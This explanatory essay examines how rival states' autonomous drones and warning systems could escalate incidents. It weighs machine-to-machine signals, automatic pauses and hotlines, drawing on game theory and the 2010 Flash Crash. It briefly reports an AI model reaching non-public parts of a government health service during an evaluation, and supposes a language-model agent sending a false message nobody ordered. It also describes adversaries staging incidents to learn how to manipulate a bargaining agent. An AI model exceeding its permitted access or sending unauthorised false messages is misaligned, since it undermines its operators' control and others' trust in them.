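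Agreements can limit harm even when governments break them. India and China had restricted weapons along their disputed border, yet their troops fought deadly clashes there from 2020. CNAS suggests that the restrictions may have prevented more deaths, because the soldiers fought with fists and clubs instead of firearms. But broken rules can also make a crisis worse. If A ignores a signal it had promised to respect, the breach may give B a reason to escalate that it would not have had without the agreement.

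### Aircraft that want to miss

TCAS has an easier task than the systems at the disputed line. Both crews want to avoid a collision, and neither cares much whether it climbs or descends. Neither gains by announcing a climb and then descending, since that could kill everyone aboard. Game theorists call this a pure coordination problem. The drone incident is closer to the game of chicken, since A and B each want the other to withdraw, and A might profit from a false signal.

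An arbitrary tie-break would be hard to transfer for the same reason. Suppose the craft with the higher identification number always had to turn back. B could send low-numbered drones to the line every night and push A's patrols out of the area without firing a shot. Airlines have no such incentive, because an aircraft gains no territory by making another descend. A and B could take turns giving way or draw lots, but either scheme would divide something of value, so their governments would have to bargain over it beforehand.

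Waiting can also be more dangerous for armed forces. CNAS argues that in naval warfare with missiles, the side that first attacks effectively is likely to win. A commander who fears an attack may therefore hesitate to honour even a one-minute pause. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of prize law, which submarines could follow only by surfacing, exposing themselves to attack. The advantage of breaking the rules proved too great, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed in the First World War.

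Supporters of fixed signals argue that the ideal rules are ones that a state would harm itself by breaking. The ban on refusing surrender has this property, because enemies who expect no mercy will fight to the end. The out-of-control signal partly has it too, because a state that abuses the signal may not be believed when one of its craft really fails.

The comparison with airliners best fits the first few seconds at the line. At second 2, both sides would benefit if B knew that A's drone had a fault. By second 6, with interceptors in the air and a battery at readiness, they also have to settle who stands down first. A fixed signal can correct the initial mistake, but the systems can't use it to settle that dispute.

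### When no signal fits

Any list of fixed signals leaves something out, such as a reason for A's two jamming drones. TCAS also has gaps. It gives no climb or descend instructions against an aircraft that does not report its altitude, or when its own aircraft is below about 1,000 feet. When several aircraft are close together, it may not achieve full separation from all of them. Pilots and controllers are already on duty to handle these cases, whereas nobody at the disputed line reads the first alert until second 40. The EU (2025) requires such collision-avoidance equipment on larger turbine-powered aeroplanes but exempts unmanned aircraft.

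Rivals may also look for gaps in the list of signals. "Grey-zone" operations are hostile acts that stay below the level of open fighting, such as harassing a ship without firing at it. Baker (2025) finds that maritime law alone is unlikely to consistently deter the use of uncrewed vessels for such operations. Baker warns that an encounter might escalate unexpectedly if the attacker misjudges which responses its opponent is prepared to use. A longer list of signals would not remove the incentive to act in ways it doesn't cover.

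A longer list of signals would also come closer to bargaining. "Two escorts approaching to assist" is a statement. "Holding position for sixty seconds" is also a statement, but it implies a promise. "Will hold for sixty seconds if you do" is an offer, even if both governments approved the wording years earlier. Advocates of fixed signals would have to exclude such offers or accept that they are letting the machines bargain.

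The two sides could instead agree on what happens when no signal applies. Horowitz and Scharre describe a "shoot-second" posture, in which autonomous craft fire only if fired on first. They argue that the result could be stable if every country adopted it. The rule needs no radio message, and at the line it would have kept both missile batteries from firing as long as neither side mistook something else for a shot. But it would have allowed all the jamming, radar locks and interceptor launches that led up to that point. A broader default would freeze both sides' forces whenever an event matched nothing on the list, until a person responded. That would cover every gap, but it would halt the machines without improving what they can communicate to each other.

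## The case for stopping the machines and letting people talk

Supporters of fixed signals treat a freeze that lasts until a person responds as a fallback, but others see it as the main remedy. They argue that fast incidents are dangerous because of their speed, so governments should slow the machines and leave the bargaining to people. At the disputed line, both sides' forces would stop escalating the clash within seconds. The official ready at minute ten would find the dispute unsettled, but not much worse than when it began.

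Governments have already started on the part of this plan that lets people talk. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) proposed a hotline for incidents involving civilian and military AI, and Washington and Beijing agreed to set up an incident channel in September 2026. But Ruhl's proposal does not include an automatic halt, and neither government has announced one. A hotline alone would not change the first ten minutes at the line.

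### Concessions are political acts

Suppose A's agent pulls the patrol back by ten kilometres, which its menu allows. Militarily, this is a small step that A can reverse within the hour. But A supports its claim to the water partly by patrolling it. The next morning, B's government could publish the radar track and ask why A's forces had left water that A calls its own. A minister deciding that night could have weighed the withdrawal against an election, a trade negotiation or a promise to an ally. The committee that approved the menu months earlier could not have known about any of these.

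Defenders of a menu can fairly reply that officials did approve the withdrawal, which makes the objection much stronger against open negotiation than against a short menu. Still, a withdrawal in a quiet month means something different from the same withdrawal the day after B's coastguard has sunk a fishing boat. Officials could remove items from the menu as circumstances change, but someone would have to remember to do it.

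Leaders tend to guard this kind of authority. Horowitz says they want to keep their options open when a conflict might escalate. Some worry even about where their own diplomats' talks may lead. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as writing that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A government with that worry would probably hesitate to let software make concessions to a rival.

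An agent with the power to concede is also worth manipulating. B could stage dozens of small incidents and record which kinds of pressure produce which concessions. If A runs the same program on every patrol, a trick that works once will work everywhere until A's engineers notice. Horowitz warns that adversaries or third parties might hack or spoof early-warning algorithms. Developers would also have to train those algorithms on simulated attacks because there are so few real ones, and a bargaining agent for military incidents would face a similar shortage of examples. Rivals can deceive people too, but a diplomat with an hour can at least ask a colleague whether the story makes sense.

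### The wargame on thinking machines

For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND ran a wargame to explore how autonomous systems might change crises fought without nuclear weapons. The players could choose how much autonomy to give their AI and autonomous systems, and they used these settings to signal resolve and commitment. The systems' speed then led to escalation that the researchers classed as inadvertent.

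RAND also judged that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding the human signals that deterrence depends on, especially signals of de-escalation. In the drone incident, if A's drones slowed down and turned side-on to B's coast, an experienced officer might take this as restraint. B's system might have rules for jamming and for crossing the line, but none for a rival trying to look harmless.

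The wargame is modest evidence. Its players used imagined systems, so it is better evidence of how commanders might use autonomy than of how real software would behave. RAND lists the judgement about de-escalation among the study's implications, separately from the insights it drew from the game. The study also predates agents built on large language models, which may interpret human signals better.

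The judgement also doesn't clearly favour human talks over a machine channel. It concerns signals that people send through conduct and tone, which have to be interpreted. A message with one agreed meaning doesn't need that interpretation, so a supporter of fixed signals could cite the same judgement.

A better argument for keeping people involved comes from a false alarm in 1983, which Horowitz recounts. The Soviet early-warning system Oko showed an incoming American nuclear attack, but the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction. No message from Washington prompted him to doubt the system. But Horowitz adds that an officer who trusted the software too much might not repeat Petrov's decision. The missile-defence crew in Iraq showed that kind of trust when they left their system to fire.

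### Would a channel invite more automation?

The players' use of autonomy settings also suggests that a machine channel could encourage governments to automate more. A government that wants to look resolute has a reason to hand more decisions to its machines, but fear of an accident helps hold it back. A channel expected to settle accidents would reduce that fear. The government might then send automated patrols to places where it now sends crews, or leave fewer officers on watch.

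Some invented figures show how a channel could make each incident safer and still lead to more exchanges of fire. Suppose A and B have 100 incidents a year and one in 100 leads to shots, so they can expect one exchange of fire a year. A channel then halves the risk to one in 200. If both governments respond by deploying so many more drones that incidents triple, they can expect 1.5 exchanges of fire a year. The channel would reduce the total only if the number of incidents less than doubled.

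This argument is untested, since no pair of rival states is known to have run such a channel. It also applies to other safety measures, including the circuit breakers that this camp favours, because a navy that trusts its automatic pause may deploy more drones as well. The argument therefore counts against a channel only if a channel reassures governments more than a pause does. It might, because governments would expect a channel to produce a settlement, whereas every pause leaves a minister with an unresolved dispute. The trouble of dealing with these disputes gives the minister a reason to keep incidents rare.

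Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* gives reason to doubt that a channel would matter much either way. He argues that whether nuclear-armed states automate dangerously depends mainly on how confident they are in their second-strike capability, their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Confident states have less need to take risks with AI. He also points out that armed forces want their systems to work, test them strictly and like to keep full control of their most destructive weapons.

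But Horowitz takes the opposite case seriously. Fast conventional warfare could make leaders fear losing before they have time to decide. They might then prepare to launch nuclear weapons on warning of an attack, or delegate the launch decision in advance. He concludes that both sides have logical arguments and that the evidence needed to choose between them does not exist.

Horowitz answers that both may be right at different times. Users tend to trust a new technology more than it deserves, and later they may trust it too little, even though it has improved. If that pattern holds for bargaining agents, a channel would be most likely to encourage reckless automation in its first years. Horowitz is mainly concerned with nuclear systems, where leaders have the strongest reasons for caution, but they may be much less careful with a patrol of six drones.

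### What hotlines have done

Ruhl describes how poor communications between Washington and Moscow were before the 1963 link. Soviet diplomats in Washington gave their telegrams to a messenger, and the ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled hoping the messenger would not stop on the way to chat with a girl. After 1963, leaders used the link to try to calm several crises, including the Six-Day War and the aftermath of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

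In 1971, the two governments added the Accidents Measures Agreement, which stressed using the hotline to communicate about accidents with nuclear weapons. It also covered warnings of planned missile launches. The agreement gave officials some idea of what to report on the hotline. Ruhl recommends a similar agreement for AI, which might cover large training runs and new AI-enabled military systems.

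The United States and China have two publicly known crisis lines, one dating from 1998 and the other, between their armed forces, from 2008. In 2020, American officials learned that the Chinese military feared an American attack. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reportedly used the military line to promise his counterpart that he would call ahead if one were coming. But Ruhl writes that China has a history of ignoring crisis communications, including during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon above the United States.

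Ruhl acknowledges that it is hard to judge how well hotlines work. Most exchanges are classified, and nobody can rerun a crisis without the hotline. The cases that become public may also be unusual.

None of the successes Ruhl lists depended on a call within minutes. Milley was correcting a mistaken belief before anyone had acted on it, and the Six-Day War left time for messages. These cases support using hotlines before a clash or between its stages, but they give little reason to think a call can stop a clash that is doubling in intensity every fourteen seconds.

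The balloon dispute points to another weakness of relying on people to talk. Balloons drift slowly, so a shortage of time cannot explain the silence. A government may refuse to answer because it has not yet settled on an explanation, or because it wants to show displeasure. A machine channel has an advantage here because B's software would acknowledge a signal within two seconds in either case, unless someone in B's capital had switched the channel off.

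One of Ruhl's scenarios closely resembles the drone incident. An American autonomous craft malfunctions in the South China Sea or loses contact with its swarm, and the American military wants to tell its Chinese counterpart that the craft's behaviour is unintended. A phone call would work well if Chinese forces had not yet reacted, but they probably would have if an automated system guarded the area.

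### The US-China incident channel

Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026. The proposal left out the dispute over chip exports, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Xi Jinping began a state visit to Washington three days later, and the two governments announced an agreement when the visit ended.

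The U.S. and China have published only very short texts. In its fact sheet, the White House promises a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted in Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reports a "communication channel for AI-related incidents" in *Urgent* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's statement was one page long and gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

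The two names may mean the same thing, but someone could read "super intelligence" as covering only the most advanced models. A patrol drone that runs on a table of rules might then be covered by the Chinese wording but not the American one.

Later statements added little. On 3 October, Brown's *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (2026) still described an emergency notification system as something the United States would propose. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described an agreed plan for a direct line on which either government could warn the other of a serious incident (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), each government would report incidents involving its own models.

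Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that talks there with Vladimir Putin also present brought no new agreement on advanced technology. The two governments had agreed on a channel but apparently had not announced that it was working.

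Neither government has named an operator for the channel. Economic officials led the negotiations, and China's commerce ministry placed the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). If the same offices ran the channel, an alert about a drone might reach a trade official before it reached a commander. At the September summit, the two governments agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. An incident like the one at the line could fall under either arrangement or neither.

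The following table draws on these accounts and on EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

| Question | Public information | Still unspecified |
|---|---|---|
| Who operates the channel? | Economic officials negotiated it | The office and staff on each side |
| What triggers an alert? | A "serious" incident involving the sender's own models | The threshold, and whether military systems count |
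| What does an alert contain? | Nothing | The facts that the sender must give |
| What happens next? | Nothing | Whether the recipient must reply, investigate or hold back its forces |
| When does it start? | The governments agreed in September to set it up | A starting date |

Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as cited by EconoTimes, that the countries lack shared criteria for notifying each other and a common understanding of how to respond. One side could therefore mistake a technical event for an attack.

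Deciding whether to alert a rival government to an AI incident could be awkward. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. If the service had belonged to a Chinese ministry, Washington would have had to decide whether a private company's exercise called for an official alert, and Beijing would then have had to decide whether to believe the explanation.

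### A line for more than two countries

A bilateral channel does not help when a third country's system is involved. The nine nuclear-armed states would need 36 lines to connect every pair, and a crisis involving several of them would require several calls at once.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit organisation, has proposed a shared crisis link called CATALINK, which it describes as a resilient global communications system intended to stop conflicts from starting or escalating. Resilience would be valuable in a crisis that began with jamming or a cyberattack, because ordinary networks might fail. With a shared system, one government could also give several others the same explanation at the same time, making conflicting versions less likely.

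CATALINK would still connect people, so it would be as slow as any other hotline, and it could not make a reluctant government answer. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), three members of the institute's staff, emphasize habit in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. Ruhl similarly wants the United States and China to build a shared culture of using hotlines, like the one the Cuban Missile Crisis created between Washington and Moscow.

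### Pausing what nobody has seen yet

The main objection to this approach is that people cannot pause an incident they do not know about. By the time the watch officer at the disputed line reads the first alert, a missile battery has been ready to fire for more than half a minute, so even an immediate order to stop would come too late.

Advocates reply that each government could write a limit into its own system, which would hold its forces as soon as a clash crossed that limit, without waiting for an officer. If both systems had to stop after two moves each, they would freeze at second 4. B's system would not mark A's coastal battery as a target, and the battery would stay on standby. Two interceptors would already be in the air, and since aircraft cannot stop in midair, the rule would have to specify where they should circle.

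A pause can work even if only one side adopts it. In the earlier arithmetic, if A's software stops responding, *a* falls to zero and so does *a* × *b*, whatever the value of *b*. B's system may finish what it has started, but it will have no new moves from A to respond to. Financial markets have the longest record of how well automatic halts work in practice.

The limit is hard to set. A loose one lets the battery get ready before the pause begins, while a tight one lets any stray craft halt the patrol. B could exploit a tight limit by sending a cheap decoy across the line whenever it wanted A's drones out of the way for ten minutes. A one-sided pause would be especially easy to abuse. B's system might also misread the pause unless A could announce that its forces were holding, so even a pause works better with at least one fixed signal.

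Software could still help during the pause without negotiating. Horowitz notes that faster detection of a missile launch could give leaders more time to think. In the drone incident, A's software could show the official that data from five drones contradict data from the sixth. The official might then be ready to call B after three minutes instead of ten.

B's official might still not answer the telephone. If the pause ran out, the loop could start again. If it lasted until both governments agreed to end it, whichever side preferred the frozen positions could keep them by staying silent. B might be happy to leave its interceptors circling near the line while A's patrol could not move. The governments could prevent this by agreeing in peacetime that when a pause expires, all forces return to where they were before the incident. They would also have to agree on where that was, which is difficult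 when B's radar and A's stray drone give positions three kilometres apart.

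## When a rival's message can be believed

The two governments could quickly settle a disagreement over three kilometres if each could believe the other's report of what its instruments showed. Negotiating agents, fixed signals and hotlines all require some of this trust. Political scientists and economists have studied the problem for decades, mostly for human leaders. Their results depend on what each side stands to gain from lying, and this incentive is much the same whether a diplomat or a program sends the message.

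### Why rivals fight when a better bargain exists

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagines two states dividing $100. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum, so war is worth $30 to each of them. Many splits would give both sides more than $30, and Fearon asks why rational leaders would still fail to agree on one.

Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational governments fight when both would do better to settle. One is that a government has private information about how strong its forces are and how much it would risk, and it may gain by exaggerating both. The other is a commitment problem, in which both sides can see a good bargain but at least one would have reason to break it. He gives less weight to the idea that some prizes cannot be divided, and Powell (2006) argues that such cases are really commitment problems.

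A channel could reduce the problem of private information if the messages are believable. It would do much less to make promises credible. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Talking does not remove that temptation, and neither does the prospect of meeting again, because a gunslinger who trusts the wrong person may not live to retaliate.

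The $100 example shows how an advantage in striking first causes this problem. If the side that attacks first wins 60 per cent of the time, each side needs at least $40 to keep the peace, and the range of workable splits narrows from $30–$70 to $40–$60. If the first attacker wins 75 per cent of the time, each side needs $55, and $100 is not enough to give both sides that much. Fearon doubts that real cases are often so extreme, but he thinks a narrower range makes other causes of war more dangerous. At the disputed line, missile batteries that could destroy each other on the ground would narrow the range. A radio link alone would not help with this, but software that can bind its owner might.

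Sometimes neither side would attack unless it expected the other to. Fearon thinks two states in this position should be able to resolve their fear of attack easily by talking, though later work suggests this can be harder than he thinks.

### What a free message can convey

Economists call messages that are free to send and bind nobody "cheap talk". In Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a sender knows something that a receiver does not, and the receiver takes an action that affects both. Crawford and Sobel prove that the sender will reveal only a range in which the truth lies. Messages are more informative when the two sides' preferences are more similar. Kono and Kandori (2021) repaired an error in the proof, and the theorem stands.

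Suppose A knows how many minutes of power the stray drone has left, and B thinks any figure from zero to ten is equally likely. B wants to keep its interceptors up for exactly as long as the drone flies, but A wants them to leave one minute earlier. If B believed exact figures, A would always report one minute too few, and B would learn to add a minute.

B can still believe a less precise message. Suppose A can say only "under seven minutes" or "over seven minutes", and B keeps its interceptors up for the average of the range, which is 3.5 or 8.5 minutes. If the drone has exactly seven minutes of power left, A would like the interceptors to stay for six, and either message leads to a time that is 2.5 minutes off. A does better with "under seven" when the drone has less power than that and with "over seven" when it has more, so it has no reason to lie. But if A wanted the interceptors gone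 at least 2.5 minutes before the drone's power ran out, B couldn't believe even this message and would learn nothing.

Threats are harder to believe. In Fearon's model, a state's rival announces what it would fight for, and the state then decides how much disputed territory to seize. If the rival loses nothing by making the announcement, the state generally seizes the same amount whatever it hears, because the rival would say anything that led the state to seize less, whether or not it was true.

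Fearon's example is the crisis of July 1914. Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate threats against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the German secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier. Russia did mean to fight, but it would have had reason to give the same warning even if it didn't.

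Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, shows that words alone can change what adversaries believe about each other's intentions. His model allows for the fact that threatened states often build arms, find new allies or strike first, rather than just standing firm or backing down. A threat can therefore leave the government that makes it worse off, which gives B some reason to believe a threat from A. B has much less reason to believe a reassurance, since it provokes none of those responses.

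### One message at second 4

The value of "this vehicle is out of control" can be worked out with some invented numbers. B's system sees a drone cross the line, and past experience suggests that accidents and attacks are equally likely. It can hold fire or strike, with these costs to B:

| B's choice | If it is an accident | If it is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | 0 | 100 |
| Strike | 50 | 30 |

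With no message, holding fire has an expected loss of 50 and striking has an expected loss of 40. B's system should therefore strike, even though half of its targets will be harmless.

Now suppose that A sends "malfunction" after every accident, and that attackers send the same message with probability *q*. When B receives this message, the chance that the drone is attacking is *q*/(1 + *q*). If one attacker in four lies, that chance is 20 per cent. B should then hold fire, because its average loss is 20 if it holds and 46 if it strikes. The average losses are equal when *q* is 5/7, or about 71 per cent, and B should strike if *q* is higher.

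But *q* will not stay low, because if the message makes B hold fire, every attacker gains by sending it. Once they all do, the chance of an attack is back to one half, B ignores the message and the expected loss is 40 again. A free message therefore changes nothing, even for honest senders.

If attackers cannot copy the message, B holds fire after every accident and strikes at every attack, and the expected loss falls to 15. If a fraction *q* of attackers can fake the message, the expected loss is 15 + 35*q* as long as *q* is below 5/7, so even a message that one attacker in five can fake brings it down to 22.

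B's need for a message also depends on how likely it already thinks an attack is. On these figures, B should strike only if the chance of an attack is above five in twelve, or about 42 per cent. In a calm year, when perhaps one crossing in ten is hostile, B should hold fire even without a message. B most needs the message in a crisis, when it suspects an attack and A has the most to gain from lying.

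### Signals that an attacker would avoid

Fearon explains that a signal is informative only if it is costly in a way that would put off a sender who was bluffing. His examples include mobilising troops, signing alliances and making promises that would embarrass a leader at home if broken. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, adds that a government must pay for mobilisation whatever happens, but that mobilisation also improves its chance of winning a war.

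These signals show a willingness to fight, and Fearon warns that they can increase the risk of war. A needs to show the opposite. The best signals for that purpose cost little after an accident but would spoil an attack:

- A's five working drones could turn back. At 180 kilometres an hour they would cover 500 metres in ten seconds, which B's radar could see. But an attacker could turn round again, so this buys time more than proof.
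- An armed drone could drop its weapons into the sea in view of B's sensors. An attacker that did this would have nothing left to attack with, although B would have to be able to tell a missile from a fuel tank.
- A could invite B to shoot down the stray and promise not to respond. After a genuine fault, A gives up a drone that it would probably lose anyway. An attacker gives up the craft it sent, unless that craft was only a decoy.

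The stray itself may be unable to do any of this, because a drone with a broken navigation unit cannot reliably turn back. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from the craft that still work. A could also send the stray's diagnostic data, but such data is easy to fabricate. B would also first need to know that A had sent it, and forged identity is a serious problem in cyber defence.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes cheap talk from "verifiable disclosure", in which a sender can withhold information but cannot lie. Under verifiable disclosure, silence becomes evidence. Suppose that 30 per cent of crossings are attacks and the rest are accidents, so that B would normally hold fire. The governments then adopt a signal that attackers cannot fake, but two in five accidents also disable the equipment needed to send it. Attackers now make up about 52 per cent of silent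 drones, so B should strike them. B's average loss falls from 30 to 23, but B now shoots down harmless drones that cannot signal, which it would have spared if the signal did not exist.

Proof can also reveal too much. Before their war in 1904, Russia thought it could easily beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at even. Fearon argues that Japan could not correct the Russians, because they had no reason to believe boasts about the quality of its army, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning less likely. A has a similar problem if an open weapons bay or a detailed fault report would show B how to defeat the next patrol.

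Words can still be useful alongside visible acts. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) models senders who combine cheap talk, which they can falsify at no direct loss, with messages that they lose something by falsifying. In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008), cheap talk can trigger inspections when they are most valuable. At the line, A might report that the stray's rudder has jammed and that the stray will hold its present course. B can check the course with its sensors within seconds. An attacker could also fly straight for a while, but it would give up the freedom to manoeuvre while doing so.

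B's system must also recognise the signal. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two crisis exercises that the Washington think tank ran in 2023 with 29 experienced national security professionals. Whether players knew how far the rival state relied on AI made no statistically significant difference to their choice of strategy in the first round. But some players feared that if they sent more surveillance craft, the rival's automated warning system would be unable to tell a show of resolve from deliberate escalation. They wanted to send clear messages to human leaders through diplomats. The exercises show what experts worry about, but they cannot show how real warning software would interpret a patrol that turned back, because the organisers scripted the rival's moves.

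### How fear spreads between peaceful governments

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, study two governments that must each decide whether to buy new weapons. Nearly all governments in the model would most like neither side to buy any, but they will buy if they expect the other to. A few are aggressors and buy regardless. Neither government knows which kind it faces.

A few aggressors can be enough to make everyone arm. Suppose a government loses 100 if it is caught unarmed and gains 1 if it is the only one armed. Weapons cost anywhere from 0 to 90, with every figure equally likely, and each government knows only its own cost. The aggressors are the governments with a cost below 1, about one in ninety.

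A government with a cost of 2 would not arm against a neighbour that was certain to be peaceful, but a one-in-ninety chance of losing 100 is enough to make it arm. Once governments like this one arm, the danger is greater for everyone else. The highest cost at which a government arms rises from 1 to 2.1, then to 3.31 and then to 4.64. By the twenty-fifth step it has passed 90, and every government arms. This happens without any hostile move, because each step is only a change in what the governments expect of one another.

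In the model, cheap talk can break this spiral. Before deciding, each government calls itself a "dove" or a "hawk". The most peaceful governments say "dove", and so do aggressors, who want to keep the other side unarmed. Governments that say "hawk" are fairly tough but not aggressors, and they care most about knowing what the other side will do.

| Messages | Result |
|---|---|
| Both say "dove" | Peaceful governments stay unarmed, but an aggressor arms |
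| Both say "hawk" | Neither arms |
| One says "hawk" and one says "dove" | Both arm |

The "hawk" message separates the governments that would have taken fright first from the doves, which stops the fear from spreading. With the numbers above, solving Baliga and Sjöström's equations gives a 58 per cent chance that both sides stay unarmed, compared with zero if they cannot talk. If aggressors were ten times rarer, that chance would be about 82 per cent. As aggressors become rarer still, the chance of an arms race falls towards zero.

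So talk makes conflict less likely overall in this model, though some exchanges end badly. When one side sends a hawkish message and the other answers with a dovish one, both arm. Peaceful governments also sometimes trust an aggressor. Baliga and Sjöström cite the 1935 naval accord, in which Hitler agreed to limit the German fleet to 35 per cent of the size of Britain's without intending to respect the limit.

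The model implies that if a fixed list of signals contained only reassuring phrases, every government would send the same one and nobody would learn anything. Adding a hawkish phrase would require both governments to program the same odd rule, under which two hawkish messages lead to restraint.

Baliga and Sjöström also say that cheap talk cannot be the solution if the underlying problem is a faulty warning system, and that their results do not apply to decisions to start a war if striking first brings a large advantage. The drone incident began with something like a false alarm, so their argument fits A's decision to alert its coastal battery better than it fits B's first misreading of the drone.

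### A provocateur joins in

Baliga and Sjöström's *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012) presents a later model in which talk does make conflict more likely. The leaders of A and B are silent, and a third party speaks in public. This provocateur knows how tough A's leader is, wants A to act aggressively, and speaks up only when A's leader is a moderate who would otherwise have stayed peaceful. B hears the provocation and expects A to turn hostile, so B almost always turns hostile too. A correctly expects this and turns hostile in response, as B predicted.

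Even the provocateur's silence does harm, because B infers from it that A's leader is not one of these wavering moderates, who were among the most likely to keep the peace, and B becomes more hawkish. Both leaders would be better off without the provocateur, whatever their own leanings.

Baliga and Sjöström give the example of the December 2001 attack on India's parliament. They write that Pakistan's intelligence agency had sponsored the militants who carried it out. India mobilised for war, and Pakistan's president moved troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one.

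The leaders cannot simply agree to ignore such messages. Each would ask for calm whether or not he planned to stay calm himself, so the request is no evidence of his intentions, and a leader who fails to react may look weak at home. The result also depends on each side becoming more hostile when it fears the other will be hostile. If a hostile move by one side made the other back down, the provocateur would have no influence.

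At the disputed line, the provocateur might be an officer in A who knows the patrol's rules and broadcasts a threat on an open frequency. A closed channel would keep that message out of the exchange between the two systems, but B would still hear it. B's government could write a rule in peacetime requiring its system to disregard anything outside the channel. Fear of looking weak, one motive for reacting, wouldn't affect software. But the broadcast might contain real information about A, which B's officials would be reluctant to ignore.

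### A reputation for honesty

The argument that a dishonest sender will always copy a free message assumes that the sender gains from the lie and loses nothing later. The political scientist Anne Sartori disputes this assumption. She argues that states' need to maintain a reputation in bargaining makes their threats more credible (summarised in Trager 2011, *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*). The same reasoning could apply when A signals "malfunction", since a lie that B caught would discredit A's later signals. Fearon accepts in a footnote that free announcements can be informative if similar encounters are likely enough to recur.

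A's incentive to be honest therefore depends heavily on how often accidents happen. Suppose a successful lie is worth 50 to A, and being believed is worth 10 in each later accident. A is better off being honest only if it expects more than five further accidents. With one accident a month, the benefits of being believed would exceed the value of the lie within half a year. With one every two years, this would take more than a decade, and few ministers plan that far ahead. If B discovers only half of A's lies, the number of accidents needed doubles to ten.

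B can discover a lie only if it learns afterwards what happened. If the stray sinks in deep water, B may never be able to check A's claim. An agreement that lets B recover and examine the wreckage would make A's signals more believable, although A would dislike handing over the technology.

High stakes are a more serious problem. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, finds that people benefit from becoming credible by consistently providing accurate information, but that at some point they can benefit from exploiting that reputation. A might report two hundred genuine faults honestly, then lie in the next report to cover a surprise attack worth 1,000. On the figures above, only the prospect of more than a hundred further accidents would deter A from that lie. Reputation can discourage A from lying to cover small probes, but it offers B little protection when an attack is so valuable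 that A would need to lie only once.

Scholars also disagree about how much reputation matters between states. In *Reputation and international politics*, Mercer examines a series of crises before the First World War and concludes that a nation's reputation is not worth fighting for. He is asking whether states should fight to look resolute, so his conclusion does not directly refute Sartori's point about honesty, but it casts doubt on the idea that governments simply apply the lessons of one crisis to the next.

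If A replaces its patrol program every few months, B has to decide whether the old program's record is evidence of how the new one will behave. An agent built on a language model might also send a false message that nobody in A ordered, and B would probably still blame A's government.

The two sides could build a track record without waiting for accidents. A's drones could broadcast their positions every day, and B could check them against its own radar. Within a month B would know whether A's equipment was accurate and whether the two systems understood each other's messages. It would know less about A's honesty, because on an ordinary day A has nothing to gain by lying about where its drones are.

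## Fast trading: how algorithms spiralled and what stopped them

Trading programs owned by rival firms react to one another's orders within milliseconds, and they have no separate channel for explaining an odd move. Exchanges keep exact records of what these programs do. If fast systems tend to escalate when they can only react to each other, there should be evidence of it in those records.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

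The Flash Crash centred on the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Each contract was worth about $50,000, and all traded on one electronic platform run by the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published the official account in September 2010 in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) analysed E-mini trades from that day and the three days before it.

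At 2:32 p.m. in New York, when prices were already unsettled, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The program was set to target 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells all day while holding very little, bought some of the contracts. Arbitrageurs also bought some and sold the matching shares at the same time, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market.

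When a program sets its selling rate by trading volume, its own sales can make it sell faster. Suppose fast traders resell each contract five times before it reaches a lasting owner. All six trades count as volume, so the program speeds up until its sales level off at a little over twice the intended rate. With eleven resales, its sales would keep growing from minute to minute. These numbers are invented, but the rule did count repeated resales of the same contract as if they were new demand.

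By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. In the fourteen seconds from 2:45:13, according to the official report, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold, because they were largely passing the same contracts among themselves.

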